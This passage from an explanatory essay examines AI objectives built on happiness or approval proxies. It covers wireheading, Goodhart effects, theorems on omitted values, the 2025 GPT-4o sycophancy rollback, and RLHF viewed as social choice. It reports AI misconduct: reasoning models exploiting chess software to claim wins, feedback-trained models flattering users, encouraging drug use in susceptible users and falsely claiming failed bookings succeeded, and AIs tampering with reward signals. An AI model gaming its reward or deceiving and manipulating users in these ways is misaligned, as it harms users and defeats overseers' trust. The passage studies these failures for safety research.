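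Robin Lee Powell raised this objection in 2006, on the mailing list where Hibbard set out his conditions for a machine that learns from human happiness. Powell wrote that the machine would find people's pleasure centers and leave them switched on. Hibbard answered that it should respond to long-term life satisfaction, which most people recognize in those who are active, have love in their lives, do meaningful work and enjoy conversation, but would not recognize in someone whose pleasure centers were always on. Powell had already written that the machine could switch on the "satisfaction centers" instead.

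Powell's point applies to any measure of people's satisfaction taken after the AI has acted on them. It is weaker against the design Hibbard published later, in which models of people as they are today rate each possible future. Today's Ben can give a low rating to a future in which he lies contentedly with an implant in his head. But a future can still score well under that design by looking good to someone who explores only a visualization of it.

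Researchers also call it "wireheading" when an AI manipulates its own reward signal. If W is a number stored in a computer, writing a larger number there may be easier than giving anyone an implant.

### The cheapest point of happiness

Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort to use under Plan X, and people's survey answers are accurate to begin with. Raising the answers by one point takes 50 units through medical care and 10 units through coaching people to answer higher.

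| | Reported total | Reported average | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| Spend it all on care | 20 | 6.67 | 20 |
| Spend it all on coaching | 28 | 9.33 | 18 |

An AI that maximizes the reported average spends everything on coaching, which makes nobody better off. It does this even if it can predict that result, because its objective covers only the answers.

The designer could send auditors to find the coached points and subtract them. If they find a share d of them, coaching yields 10(1 − d) points and care yields 2, so the AI switches to care only if the auditors find more than 80%. The AI could also spend some of its effort on hiding the coaching.

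A weak AI might never come across the idea of coaching. Suppose one in 1,000 plans open to an AI raises the reported total by 10 and helps nobody, while every other plan raises the reported and true totals by 2. An AI that considers 10 plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding a useless plan. An AI that considers 5,000 has a more than 99% chance, and it will choose the useless plan because that plan scores higher. The more capable AI therefore gets a much better score and does less good.

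The survey total is a proxy, a measurable quantity that an AI optimizes in place of the thing people want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how this happens when developers train language models. Early in training, answers that score higher usually are better. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward kinds of answers that were rare in the evaluator's training data. The scores of these answers depend mostly on superficial features that tend to go with quality, such as length.

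The result of choosing the highest-scoring plan depends on how large the errors can get. Each plan's score is its true benefit plus an error. If benefits and errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread, half of any extra score is real benefit on average, so a plan that scores 10 points above the average plan is about 5 points better. Searching for higher scores then still increases the benefit, though the gap between score and benefit also grows. But if huge errors are much more common than huge benefits, the highest-scoring plans are mostly those with huge errors, and searching harder eventually stops helping.

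*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that general-purpose AI is probably in this worse position, because errors can grow along any of the many dimensions a proxy leaves out. This seems right for reported happiness. Medicine and friendship can help Chidi only up to a point, but his reported happiness can rise from 2 to 10 without any change in his life.

### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves more general results about objectives that cover only part of what people value. In its model, a list of attributes describes everything that matters to a person. More of each attribute is better, and each has a lowest possible value. Resources are limited, so beyond some point an AI can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The AI has a fixed objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it keeps changing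 the world until that objective is as high as it can be.

If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could get a higher score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the wellbeing of the community. Total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose revenue and quality start at 3, diversity and wellbeing start at 6, and none of them can fall below 0. Total value then starts at 18.

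The AI's objective includes only revenue and quality. If it raises those two equally and takes resources equally from the other two, total value rises until all four are at 5, where it reaches 20. The AI keeps going because its objective is still rising. It stops when revenue and quality are at about 7.07 and the other two are at 0. By then total value has fallen to 14.1, which is less than at the start.

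Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the loss can be as large as one likes. Their proof assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or very bad, and that some attribute missing from the score can fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), Neth points out that attributes often can't fall that low. In one example, value is happiness plus beauty, and the AI maximizes happiness alone because beauty is hard to measure. The best feasible world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64, but the AI produces a world with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This is worse than a starting world with 3 of each but slightly better than one with 2 of each, where the AI could take away only 2 points of beauty. Neth adds that the theorem about unlimited loss doesn't apply to any scale of value with a lowest point, although a proxy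 can still do harm on such a scale.

Neth therefore proposes a simpler condition, which is that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every feasible world in which it is at its minimum is worse than today's. If so, an AI that fully maximizes the proxy makes things worse. Suppose a happiness score leaves out freedom. Anyone who thinks no feasible gain in happiness could make up for losing all freedom should expect maximizing that score to end badly. Someone who thinks only happiness matters will disagree, and for them the argument applies only to any part of happiness the score doesn't measure. The result also covers only the end state of optimization, so a designer can't use it to predict how soon the harm would begin.

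*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that including every attribute in the objective doesn't solve the problem if the objective trades them off at the wrong rates. Suppose people's real values are 2a + b and the AI maximizes a + 2b. If a + b can be at most 10, the AI chooses 10 of b and none of a, which gives people a value of 10 out of a possible 20. If instead a² + b² can be at most 100, people get 17.9 out of a possible 22.4. The same mistake loses half the value in the first case and a fifth in the second. An average of life-satisfaction survey responses is likely to contain such mistakes, because the data leave the exchange rate between goods such as jobs and income so uncertain.

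Cross and colleagues also show that a dangerous objective can pass a strict test. In one example, an AI controls two railway switches. It values three of the four possible settings exactly as people do, but gives its highest value to the fourth, which makes two trains crash. They prove that such objectives exist, but not that training is likely to produce one.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable AI about human preferences to make a fixed objective safe. They prove that the number of bits is at least

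D / p

For each exact outcome, there is some chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of those chances. D depends on V, the value below which a result counts as a catastrophe, and on ε, which is roughly the value an AI would produce by optimizing an arbitrary goal:

D = V log₂(V / ε) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V) / (1 − ε))

If V is 0.5, ε is 0.01 and p is one in a billion, the designer needs at least 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes. A company could easily supply that much data, but Marklund and colleagues expect the real requirement to be far greater, because a full description of one future might take terabytes and the designer might need millions or billions of safe alternatives.

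The proof assumes that learning the value of one outcome tells the AI nothing about any other. This is plainly false of happiness, since what hurts one person usually hurts another. Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement stays very large even if an AI can generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but they still assume that it can't generalize between groups. The result is therefore more a warning that the task could be very hard than an estimate of its difficulty.

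More encouragingly, they also prove that even if the designer can communicate very little, there is usually some proxy that does good as long as the AI optimizes it only weakly. The AI that considered just 10 plans was optimizing weakly, and the highest-scoring plan it found was usually one that really helped people.

### The dispute over smiling faces

In 2006, Hibbard argued with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, about whether a machine clever enough to be dangerous would misunderstand what its designers meant by happiness.

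In a draft book chapter, Yudkowsky discussed Hibbard's 2001 proposal for machines that learn to recognize happiness in faces, voices and body language. He asked whether a very powerful version would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, objected that such a machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley from a human face. He said that even simple neural networks could learn to tell them apart.

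In a later essay, *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky accepted that the machine could distinguish a smiling person from a molecular smiley, but argued that it might still put both in the same category. Suppose designers train it on pictures of smiling people, labelled good, and pictures of frowns, cats and boats, labelled bad. The rule "smiling people are good" fits all the labels, but so does "anything shaped like a smile is good". A machine that learned the broader rule could count the molecular smiley as good even though it could distinguish it from a person.

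He illustrated the problem with a story that he said might not be true. In the story, US Army researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, but it learned to recognize cloudy days instead, because they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

Even an AI that got the category right could do harm. Yudkowsky expected a machine built to seek human smiles to behave well while it could produce them only by pleasing its programmers. Once it was powerful enough, he expected it to fix people's faces into permanent smiles. A reader of the essay suggested a more plausible danger, an AI that drugs the water supply and leaves everyone profoundly content. This example is also harder for Hibbard to answer, because the AI has recognized human contentment correctly.

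By the time of the 2006 exchange, Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the machine would keep learning from people how to recognize their emotions, instead of relying on a concept of happiness that designers had fixed in advance. This would let people correct mistakes the designers hadn't foreseen, but it would also give the machine an incentive to influence the people it was learning from.

Rob Bensinger raises a related objection in his post *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. An AI might understand exactly what its designers meant by happiness and still pursue something else, because understanding a goal is different from having it.

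Hibbard has turned out to be largely right about recognition. Current language models usually interpret loosely worded requests correctly, and they can easily explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. A designer today could give an AI a far better description of happiness than a set of labelled photographs.

But understanding what people mean has not been enough to make models act on it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes an experiment in which researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to beat a chess program. When the models judged that they couldn't win with legal moves, they often exploited flaws in the software to record a win, though they very likely knew what winning at chess means. This shows that intelligence alone doesn't prevent AI systems from ignoring what people mean, but not that capable systems will generally do so.

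Hibbard could reply that designers should make the AI maximize its own understanding of happiness. This would be better than counting smiles, but training would still have to give the AI that goal reliably, and its understanding of happiness would have to stay accurate in futures unlike anything in its training data. In another essay, *Fake Utility Functions*, Yudkowsky also objects that people value many things besides happiness. An AI that gave them everything they wanted except control over their own lives could still create a terrible future.

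### Approval in place of happiness

Nobody has built an AI that maximizes average happiness, so the closest evidence comes from chatbots trained to win people's approval, usually for one answer at a time.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days after the release. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier statement about the update.

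The ChatGPT update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company's tests didn't catch the problem. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that some experts had raised concerns about the model's style, but that OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreeableness. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company was persuaded to release the update by good results in A/B tests, which give some users the old version and others the new one.

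People liked the update in tests, but many complained once they saw how it behaved over time. OpenAI said the problem was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The episode is good evidence that immediate approval can rise while users come to think the product is getting worse. It is weaker evidence about wellbeing, because complaints about a chatbot don't show whether anyone's life went worse. Thumbs-up ratings also weren't the only cause. OpenAI had made several changes at once, and ChatGPT's memory feature seems to have made the flattery stronger.

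In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when a model is trained only for user approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model whose developer had trained it to be safe. Other language models played the users and gave simulated thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model on those ratings.

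In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. The original model behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but within a few rounds of training it encouraged drug use and claimed to have made bookings that had failed.

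The researchers first made every simulated user reward this behavior, which is unrealistic for therapy. When they made only 2% of the therapy users susceptible, the model learned to identify them from hints about their character. It encouraged those users' harmful habits and gave everyone else sensible advice.

If the score is average approval, a model can raise it by encouraging susceptible users instead of giving them sensible advice. Suppose 98% of users approve of sensible advice 70% of the time. The other 2% approve of it only 20% of the time, but they approve of encouragement 90% of the time. If the model gives everyone sensible advice, its average approval is 69%. If it gives the 2% encouragement instead, the average rises to 70.4%. The other users are unaffected, so the score includes no penalty for the change. A company watching the average would see a slight improvement.

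Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often missed the change in the models. Adding safety examples to the training data improved some test scores but did little to stop the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up 75% of the data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. With the filter, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

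The researchers designed the susceptible users to reward bad advice, so we can't infer from the experiment how common such people are or how easily a model could find them. It does show that training can lead even an initially well-behaved model to use a harmful way of winning approval, if one exists. The model still gave most users good advice, so it hadn't lost the ability to do so.

Experiments with real people have also found that what they like may not be good for them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues compared how flattering and non-flattering AI affected people who were in a conflict with someone else. Flattery made people less willing to repair the conflict, yet they rated the flattering AI's answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. The flattering AI was less likely to mention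 the other person or their point of view, which may partly explain the result.

Some of the harm from this flattery falls on people outside the conversation. A friend who never gets an apology, for example, can't rate the chatbot. An average that included the friend's happiness could reflect the loss, which is one advantage of W over approval. But the experiment measured what people intended to do, not how their relationships turned out, and some conflicts are not worth repairing.

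People's willingness to follow advice is not a reliable sign of benefit either. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people had 20-minute conversations with an AI and later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that their wellbeing did not improve. One short conversation may be too little to change anyone's wellbeing, so this is not evidence that the advice did harm. People also don't accept advice blindly. *Tailored to you* cites an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which few people adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly.

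Anderson and colleagues blame much of the problem on timing. People rate an answer right after reading it, but regret or progress toward a goal may take weeks to appear. An AI maximizing W over many years would be less likely to flatter Ben if flattery eventually drove away his friends and lowered his score. It would also have time to use methods that wouldn't earn a chatbot a thumbs-up, such as gradually lowering what a whole generation expects from life.

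## How present training methods already aggregate people's preferences

Chatbot developers already turn many people's judgments into a single score and train an AI to raise it. The score reflects which answers people prefer, not how happy they are, but building it involves most of the same choices as building W.

### From comparisons to a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe its standard form. People known as raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then train a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. It usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model, the same formula that turned rankings of pleasant scenarios into scores. The chance that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

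1 / (1 + e^−(r1 − r2))

Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as likely as possible. If 60% of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 1's score should be higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41.

Finally, the developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. In the ideal case, the trained model gives answer y with a probability proportional to

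base(y) × e^(s × r(y))

where base(y) is its probability before this step and s is how strongly the training favors high scores. If the two answers were equally likely at first, the model gives answer 1 60% of the time when s is 1, and 98% of the time when s is 10. A modest majority among raters can become near-unanimity in the model's answers.

The method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared opinion. This is reasonable when they are checking arithmetic. But when raters disagree because they want different things, fitting one score to all their choices aggregates their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) describes loss functions, the measures of error that training minimizes, as implicit aggregation rules.

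RLHF therefore settles the five questions behind Plan X and Plan Y, mostly by default. It measures approval of an answer by having raters choose between two answers. Each choice counts the same however much the rater cares, and only the raters' preferences count. The rule for combining their preferences follows from the Bradley-Terry formula.

### Reward models and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that an idealized reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, an old rule for combining preferences. An answer's Borda score here is the share of comparisons it would win against other answers drawn at random from the pool.

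The proof is short. Suppose the reward model has unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score. If it predicts fewer wins for answer y than y actually gets, raising r(y) improves the fit. If it predicts more, lowering r(y) does. At the best fit, the two shares are equal:

Borda(y) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

where z ranges over the pool. The right-hand side goes up whenever r(y) does, so the answer with the higher reward is always the one with the higher Borda score.

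Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

In one example, a majority prefers answer A to each of the other answers, but the reward model ranks answer B first because nobody ranks B last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count, which produces this ranking, favors broadly acceptable answers over those with narrower but stronger support. Critics of this method say it rewards bland answers.

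Before training, many prominent projects replace the raters' individual choices on each pair of answers with the majority's choice. Training then follows a different rule, named after Arthur Copeland, which ranks each answer by how many others it beats in a majority vote. Answer A comes first under that rule, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning can change which answer wins.

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% who like A best pretend to like B least, B's score falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A wins.

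Real reward models fall well short of the ideal because they are trained on few comparisons and a single network has to score every answer to every prompt. The theorem therefore describes the goal of training more than its result.

### Near-duplicate answers

Suppose that C is B with a typing error. If raters compare only A and B, 60% prefer A. Adding C gives B an opponent that it always beats, which moves B into first place even though no rater's opinion has changed. Using the Borda count to get around Arrow's theorem means accepting such reversals.

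This problem can arise in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. The size of the effect depends on how raters treat the copies. If they split evenly between B and its copy, B scores only 0.45 and A stays first. Even then, the copies change the pool that every other answer is compared against, so they can reorder answers unrelated to B.

Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that Ariel Procaccia and co-authors published in 2025. It weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so near-copies share a weight instead of each getting a full one. The method still needs a definition of closeness, which isn't easy to give because answers with opposite meanings, such as "take the pill" and "don't take the pill", can differ by one word.

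### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but only by 0.1 on a common scale of welfare, while 40% prefer B by 1.0. If everyone always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and gets the higher reward. Averaged over everyone, choosing A instead of B gains 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for the people who prefer A and loses 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.40 for the people who prefer B, which is more than six times as much.

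Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and prefer responses about something other than the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. RLHF trains the chatbot to mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but some poorer students never learn how they could afford college.

Comparisons do carry some information about strength of preference if people choose less consistently when they care less. Suppose someone picks an answer that is better for them by d with probability

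1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where a higher β means more reliable choices. With β at 5, A's supporters pick A only 62% of the time, while B's supporters almost always pick B. A then wins just 38% of all comparisons, and the reward model correctly prefers B. Once β passes about 16, A's supporters choose so reliably that A wins again. Inconsistent choices are useful here, because perfectly consistent ones reveal only which answer each person prefers.

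This works only if β is the same for everyone. Otherwise a careful rater with mild preferences looks like a careless one with strong preferences, and comparing people fails in the same way as when Chidi's points were a different size from Ana's.

### How much average welfare can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the possible damage by a method's distortion, which is the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. The paper assumes that each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that people choose according to the formula above.

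If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

D = (β / 2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

even with unlimited raters. For large β this is about β/2. When the language model is free to move as far as it likes from its earlier behavior, RLHF's distortion is at most D², and for large β it is at least about β.

| β | Chance of picking an answer that is better by 1 | D, the best possible guarantee | D², the upper limit for RLHF |
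|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.00 |

A population designed to defeat any method shows where D comes from. Suppose β is 5 and about 2.5% of people value answer A at 1 and every other answer at 0, while everyone else values A at 0 and each other answer at 0.01. When A is compared with another answer, the first group picks A almost every time and the second group picks it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits the raters exactly in half. A's average utility is 0.0247, about 2.5 times the 0.0098 of any other answer, but no method can identify A from the data.

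RLHF does much worse when a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behavior. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The reward model fits the most frequent comparisons and may rank a rarely compared pair of answers in the wrong order. If the language model almost always produces one of those two answers, training pushes it toward the worse one. If developers also choose pairs so that the choice of one answer depends on the other, the distortion can be unbounded even for a fixed β.

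The exponential result requires the answers that raters compare to differ greatly from those the model tends to give. If developers sample the compared answers from the model they are about to train, the mismatch disappears, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

The other assumptions also differ from practice. The 0-to-1 scale makes everyone's utilities comparable by assumption, as Hibbard's limits did. The analysis considers one prompt at a time, so it ignores errors from generalizing across prompts. Distortion describes the worst-case population, so it limits what a developer can promise but doesn't estimate how much welfare present chatbots lose.

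### Overruling a unanimous preference

If everyone prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted reward model at least gives the preferred answer a higher reward, because that answer has a higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer. The failure affects Bradley-Terry training and a wide range of similar methods. The paper's counterexample uses six answers and two groups of raters.

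*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows the cause more simply, using a single rater. Suppose each answer has two features, and the rater gives the first a weight of 0.5 and the second a weight of 1. The reward model must learn its own two weights, whose squares have to add up to 1.

| Answer | Features | Value to the rater | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
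| A | (1, 0) | 0.5 | About 1.00 |
| B | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| C | (−0.1, 0.1) | 0.05 | About −0.09 |

The rater prefers C to B, but the reward model ranks B above C. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which stands out on the first feature, and the fit improves most when the model widens the gaps between A and the other two. The model therefore puts almost all its weight on the first feature and gets the small difference between B and C wrong.

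Ordinary training doesn't impose such a limit on the weights, but disagreement among raters has a similar effect. When some raters prefer A and others prefer B, a large gap between A and B in either direction fits some raters' choices badly, so training keeps the weights small.

The theorem matches practice when developers freeze a language model's internal features and train only a final layer on top. Developers often train the features too, which makes the reward model more flexible, but Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail for polynomials of any fixed degree and for networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width. These results don't establish how often this happens in large reward models. Perfect agreement is rare among thousands of raters, but it is more likely when a developer combines a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty, and treats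 each one as a voter.

Proposed fixes involve trade-offs. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that builds the ranking from the top, choosing for each position the answer that wins the most majority contests among those the features allow there. The rule never overrules a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the usual training and change the data. If the compared answers all differ by the same amount and their differences evenly cover all directions in the space of features, a linear reward model respects unanimity, though it can still contradict a consistent majority. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, instead penalize a linear model for each unanimous or majority preference it gets wrong. On real data from a deliberation experiment, their method reduced such violations by about 16% compared with standard Bradley-Terry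 training.

### Asking raters for more

A better aggregation rule can't recover information that nobody collected. Suppose one answer gives everyone a utility of 2, and another gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but a rule that multiplies utilities ranks the first answer higher. People's choices between the two answers would split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent, so comparisons alone aren't enough to apply that rule.

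Halpern and colleagues describe several studies in which collecting slightly more information from each person helps developers learn people's preferences. With two comparisons per person, a developer can check whether each person's choices match. If half the raters strongly prefer short answers and half strongly prefer long ones, the two choices will nearly always match, whereas if everyone is indifferent, they will match only half the time. Under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the whole distribution of preferences, and a developer can then apply any social welfare function to it. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can achieve something similar. The time someone takes to choose may also indicate how much they care.

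These results rely on simple models of preference, and more data is not enough if the method ignores it. Gölz and colleagues show that D remains a lower limit for any rule that rarely picks an answer that would lose a majority vote against every other answer, however many comparisons each person makes. The Borda count and most other respected voting rules have this property. To guarantee more average welfare, a developer would sometimes have to serve an answer that loses all of those votes, because a few people care about it so much.

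### Nash learning from human feedback

Another approach, Nash learning from human feedback, compares answers in pairs instead of giving each one a score. Two versions of a language model each answer a prompt, and a preference model predicts which answer a random rater would prefer. The goal is a version that no rival can beat on average. If one answer wins a majority against every other answer, the trained model always gives that answer. If the majority preferences form a cycle, the model mixes the options. In the example of the park, the clinic and the school, it would recommend each a third of the time.

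Gölz and colleagues prove that this method's distortion is never worse than D, so it has the best guarantee available from one comparison per person. The guarantee holds even when a penalty keeps the model close to its earlier behavior, the setting in which RLHF can fail badly.

Even the best available guarantee can be weak. In the example with slight and strong preferences, if people choose reliably, Nash learning always gives the answer that 60% of people slightly prefer. That answer produces less than a sixth of the average welfare that the other would.

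The guarantee also covers only the population as a whole. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend it to many overlapping groups at once by letting the model give different answers to members of different groups. They tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with the ratings. They compared what each of six groups received with the best single mix of coffees for that group.

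| Method | Average distortion for the worst-served group |
|---|---|
| The new groupwise method | 1.08 |
| Coffee chosen at random | 1.12 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 |

Nash learning raised average welfare across the population but left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did. The coffee test is small, and the researchers chose the groups by judgment after looking at some of the data. The approach also requires that different people can receive different things. A chatbot can describe the Pell Grant to one student and not another, but a hospital with one kidney can't give it to two patients.

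### Each person's gain or loss

For shared decisions, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, propose looking directly at what a model does to each person. They describe every option by a list of features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. For a model that chooses between two options with features x1 and x2, and picks the first with probability p, they define

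impact = average of (p − 1/2) × (x1 − x2)

over all the choices the model will face. The impact shows how much more of each feature the model delivers than a coin flip would. Multiplying it by a person's weights and adding up gives that person's gain or loss.

Suppose a chatbot's impact is +0.3 for detail and −0.1 for warmth. Ana, who weights detail at 2 and warmth at 1, gains 0.5. Ben, who weights detail at −0.5 and warmth at 2, loses 0.35.

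A model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons has the same impact as one that answers each question by picking a rater at random and copying their choice. This assumes that the questions in training resemble those in use, and that the model reproduces the raters' split instead of always giving the highest-scoring answer. Copying a random rater gives minorities some influence, but it doesn't account for how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when a small group has a very strong preference and most people weakly prefer the opposite, this method can lose almost all the available welfare.

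Because each person's gain is a simple sum, a designer can set a floor for it. The AI then maximizes average welfare without letting anyone lose more than a chosen amount. This is equivalent to maximizing a weighted average that gives extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. Setting the floor at zero leaves nobody worse off than under a coin flip, and setting it as high as possible protects the worst-off person first.

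Wojtowicz and colleagues computed the effects using people's real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. The chatbot data came from 2,387 raters. Pooled training, copying a random rater and directly maximizing average welfare each left some raters worse off than a coin flip would have. A welfare floor eliminated losses below it, but raising the floor lowered average welfare, mostly because it protected a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with everyone else's.

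In all four datasets, copying a random rater lost only a limited share of the best possible average, so the extreme case in the proof did not arise. In the trolley and chatbot data, people disagreed about which features were good or bad, while in the kidney and food data they disagreed mostly about how much the features mattered.

A loss in this analysis means getting answers that suit someone less well than random ones would, which may have little effect on their life. The chatbot results reduce each answer to 15 features, so the guarantees don't cover anything people care about that those features miss. The strength of each rater's preferences is estimated from how consistently they chose, so the average gives less weight to someone who clicked through the questions in a hurry.

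## Proposals for keeping the aim while avoiding its failures

A designer who accepts the objections so far may still want AI to improve people's lives. Most proposals for doing so keep some measure of welfare but change how certain the AI is about it, how hard the AI tries to raise it, who defines it, or which decisions depend on it.

### Objectives that admit uncertainty

Impossibility theorems in population ethics show that no complete ranking of populations meets every condition people find reasonable. A designer might try combining the rival rules, for instance by maximizing total happiness plus 10 billion times average happiness. Population A, the 10 billion people at 9, then scores 180 billion, and Population Z, the trillion people at 0.1, scores 101 billion, so the AI prefers A. But 10 trillion people at 0.1 would score 1,001 billion, and the AI would prefer them to A. *Impossibility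 and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) points out that an exchange rate that suits today's population fails once technology allows a much larger one, because the total then far outweighs the average.

Eckersley proposes using a partial order, which lets an AI judge one outcome better than another, judge the two equal, or leave them unranked. Leaving them unranked is different from calling them equal. If A and Z were equal, making one person in A slightly happier would make A better than Z, but if they are unranked, such a small change would probably leave them unranked.

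An AI can't limit its doubt to a single comparison. Take A, Z and A+ (A plus 990 billion people at 0.01) again. Many people would like three things to be true: A+ is at least as good as A, Z is better than A+, and A is better than Z. An AI that accepts the first two can't leave A and Z unranked, because the first two imply that Z is better than A. Eckersley proves that in any impossibility theorem whose conditions form a circle like this, at least two of the conditions can be met only uncertainly. For each of these, the AI leaves unranked a pair of outcomes that the condition requires it to rank. Here, the AI could be sure that Z is better than A+ but unsure how A compares with either.

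The AI could instead assign probabilities to different complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three conditions, so the probabilities of breaking each condition add up to at least 1, and the largest must be at least a third. For a circle of n conditions, this minimum is 1/n.

The AI still has to act when it can't rank its options. Eckersley suggests it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look for a clearly better option, treat the options as equal, or do research to break the tie, but he admits none is ideal. Treating unranked options as equal can lead an AI from Z to A and then from A to A+, even though it is sure A+ is worse than Z. The AI could prevent this by remembering what it has given up. Doing nothing can be worse than either option, as when an AI that can't rank two patients leaves a hospital bed empty. Asking people helps only if they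 have an answer, and Eckersley expects supervisors who judge one pair at a time to run into the same conflicts. A supervisor might approve the move from A to A+ and then the move from A+ to Z, though she would have refused to go straight from A to Z.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) proposes building the partial order from what people agree on. An AI would have to respect any ranking that society broadly shares, such as that saving lives is good, and would get no instruction where people disagree. Among Ana, Ben and Chidi, unanimity leaves Plans X and Y unranked. To rank more options, Korinek and Balwit would accept near-universal agreement, but even that can produce a circular ranking. Suppose 100 people rank 100 options in the same repeating order, with each person starting one option later than the person before. Then 99 of them prefer the first option to the second, 99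 prefer the second to the third, and so on, until 99 prefer the last to the first. Real opinions are unlikely to follow this pattern, but a high threshold for agreement doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking.

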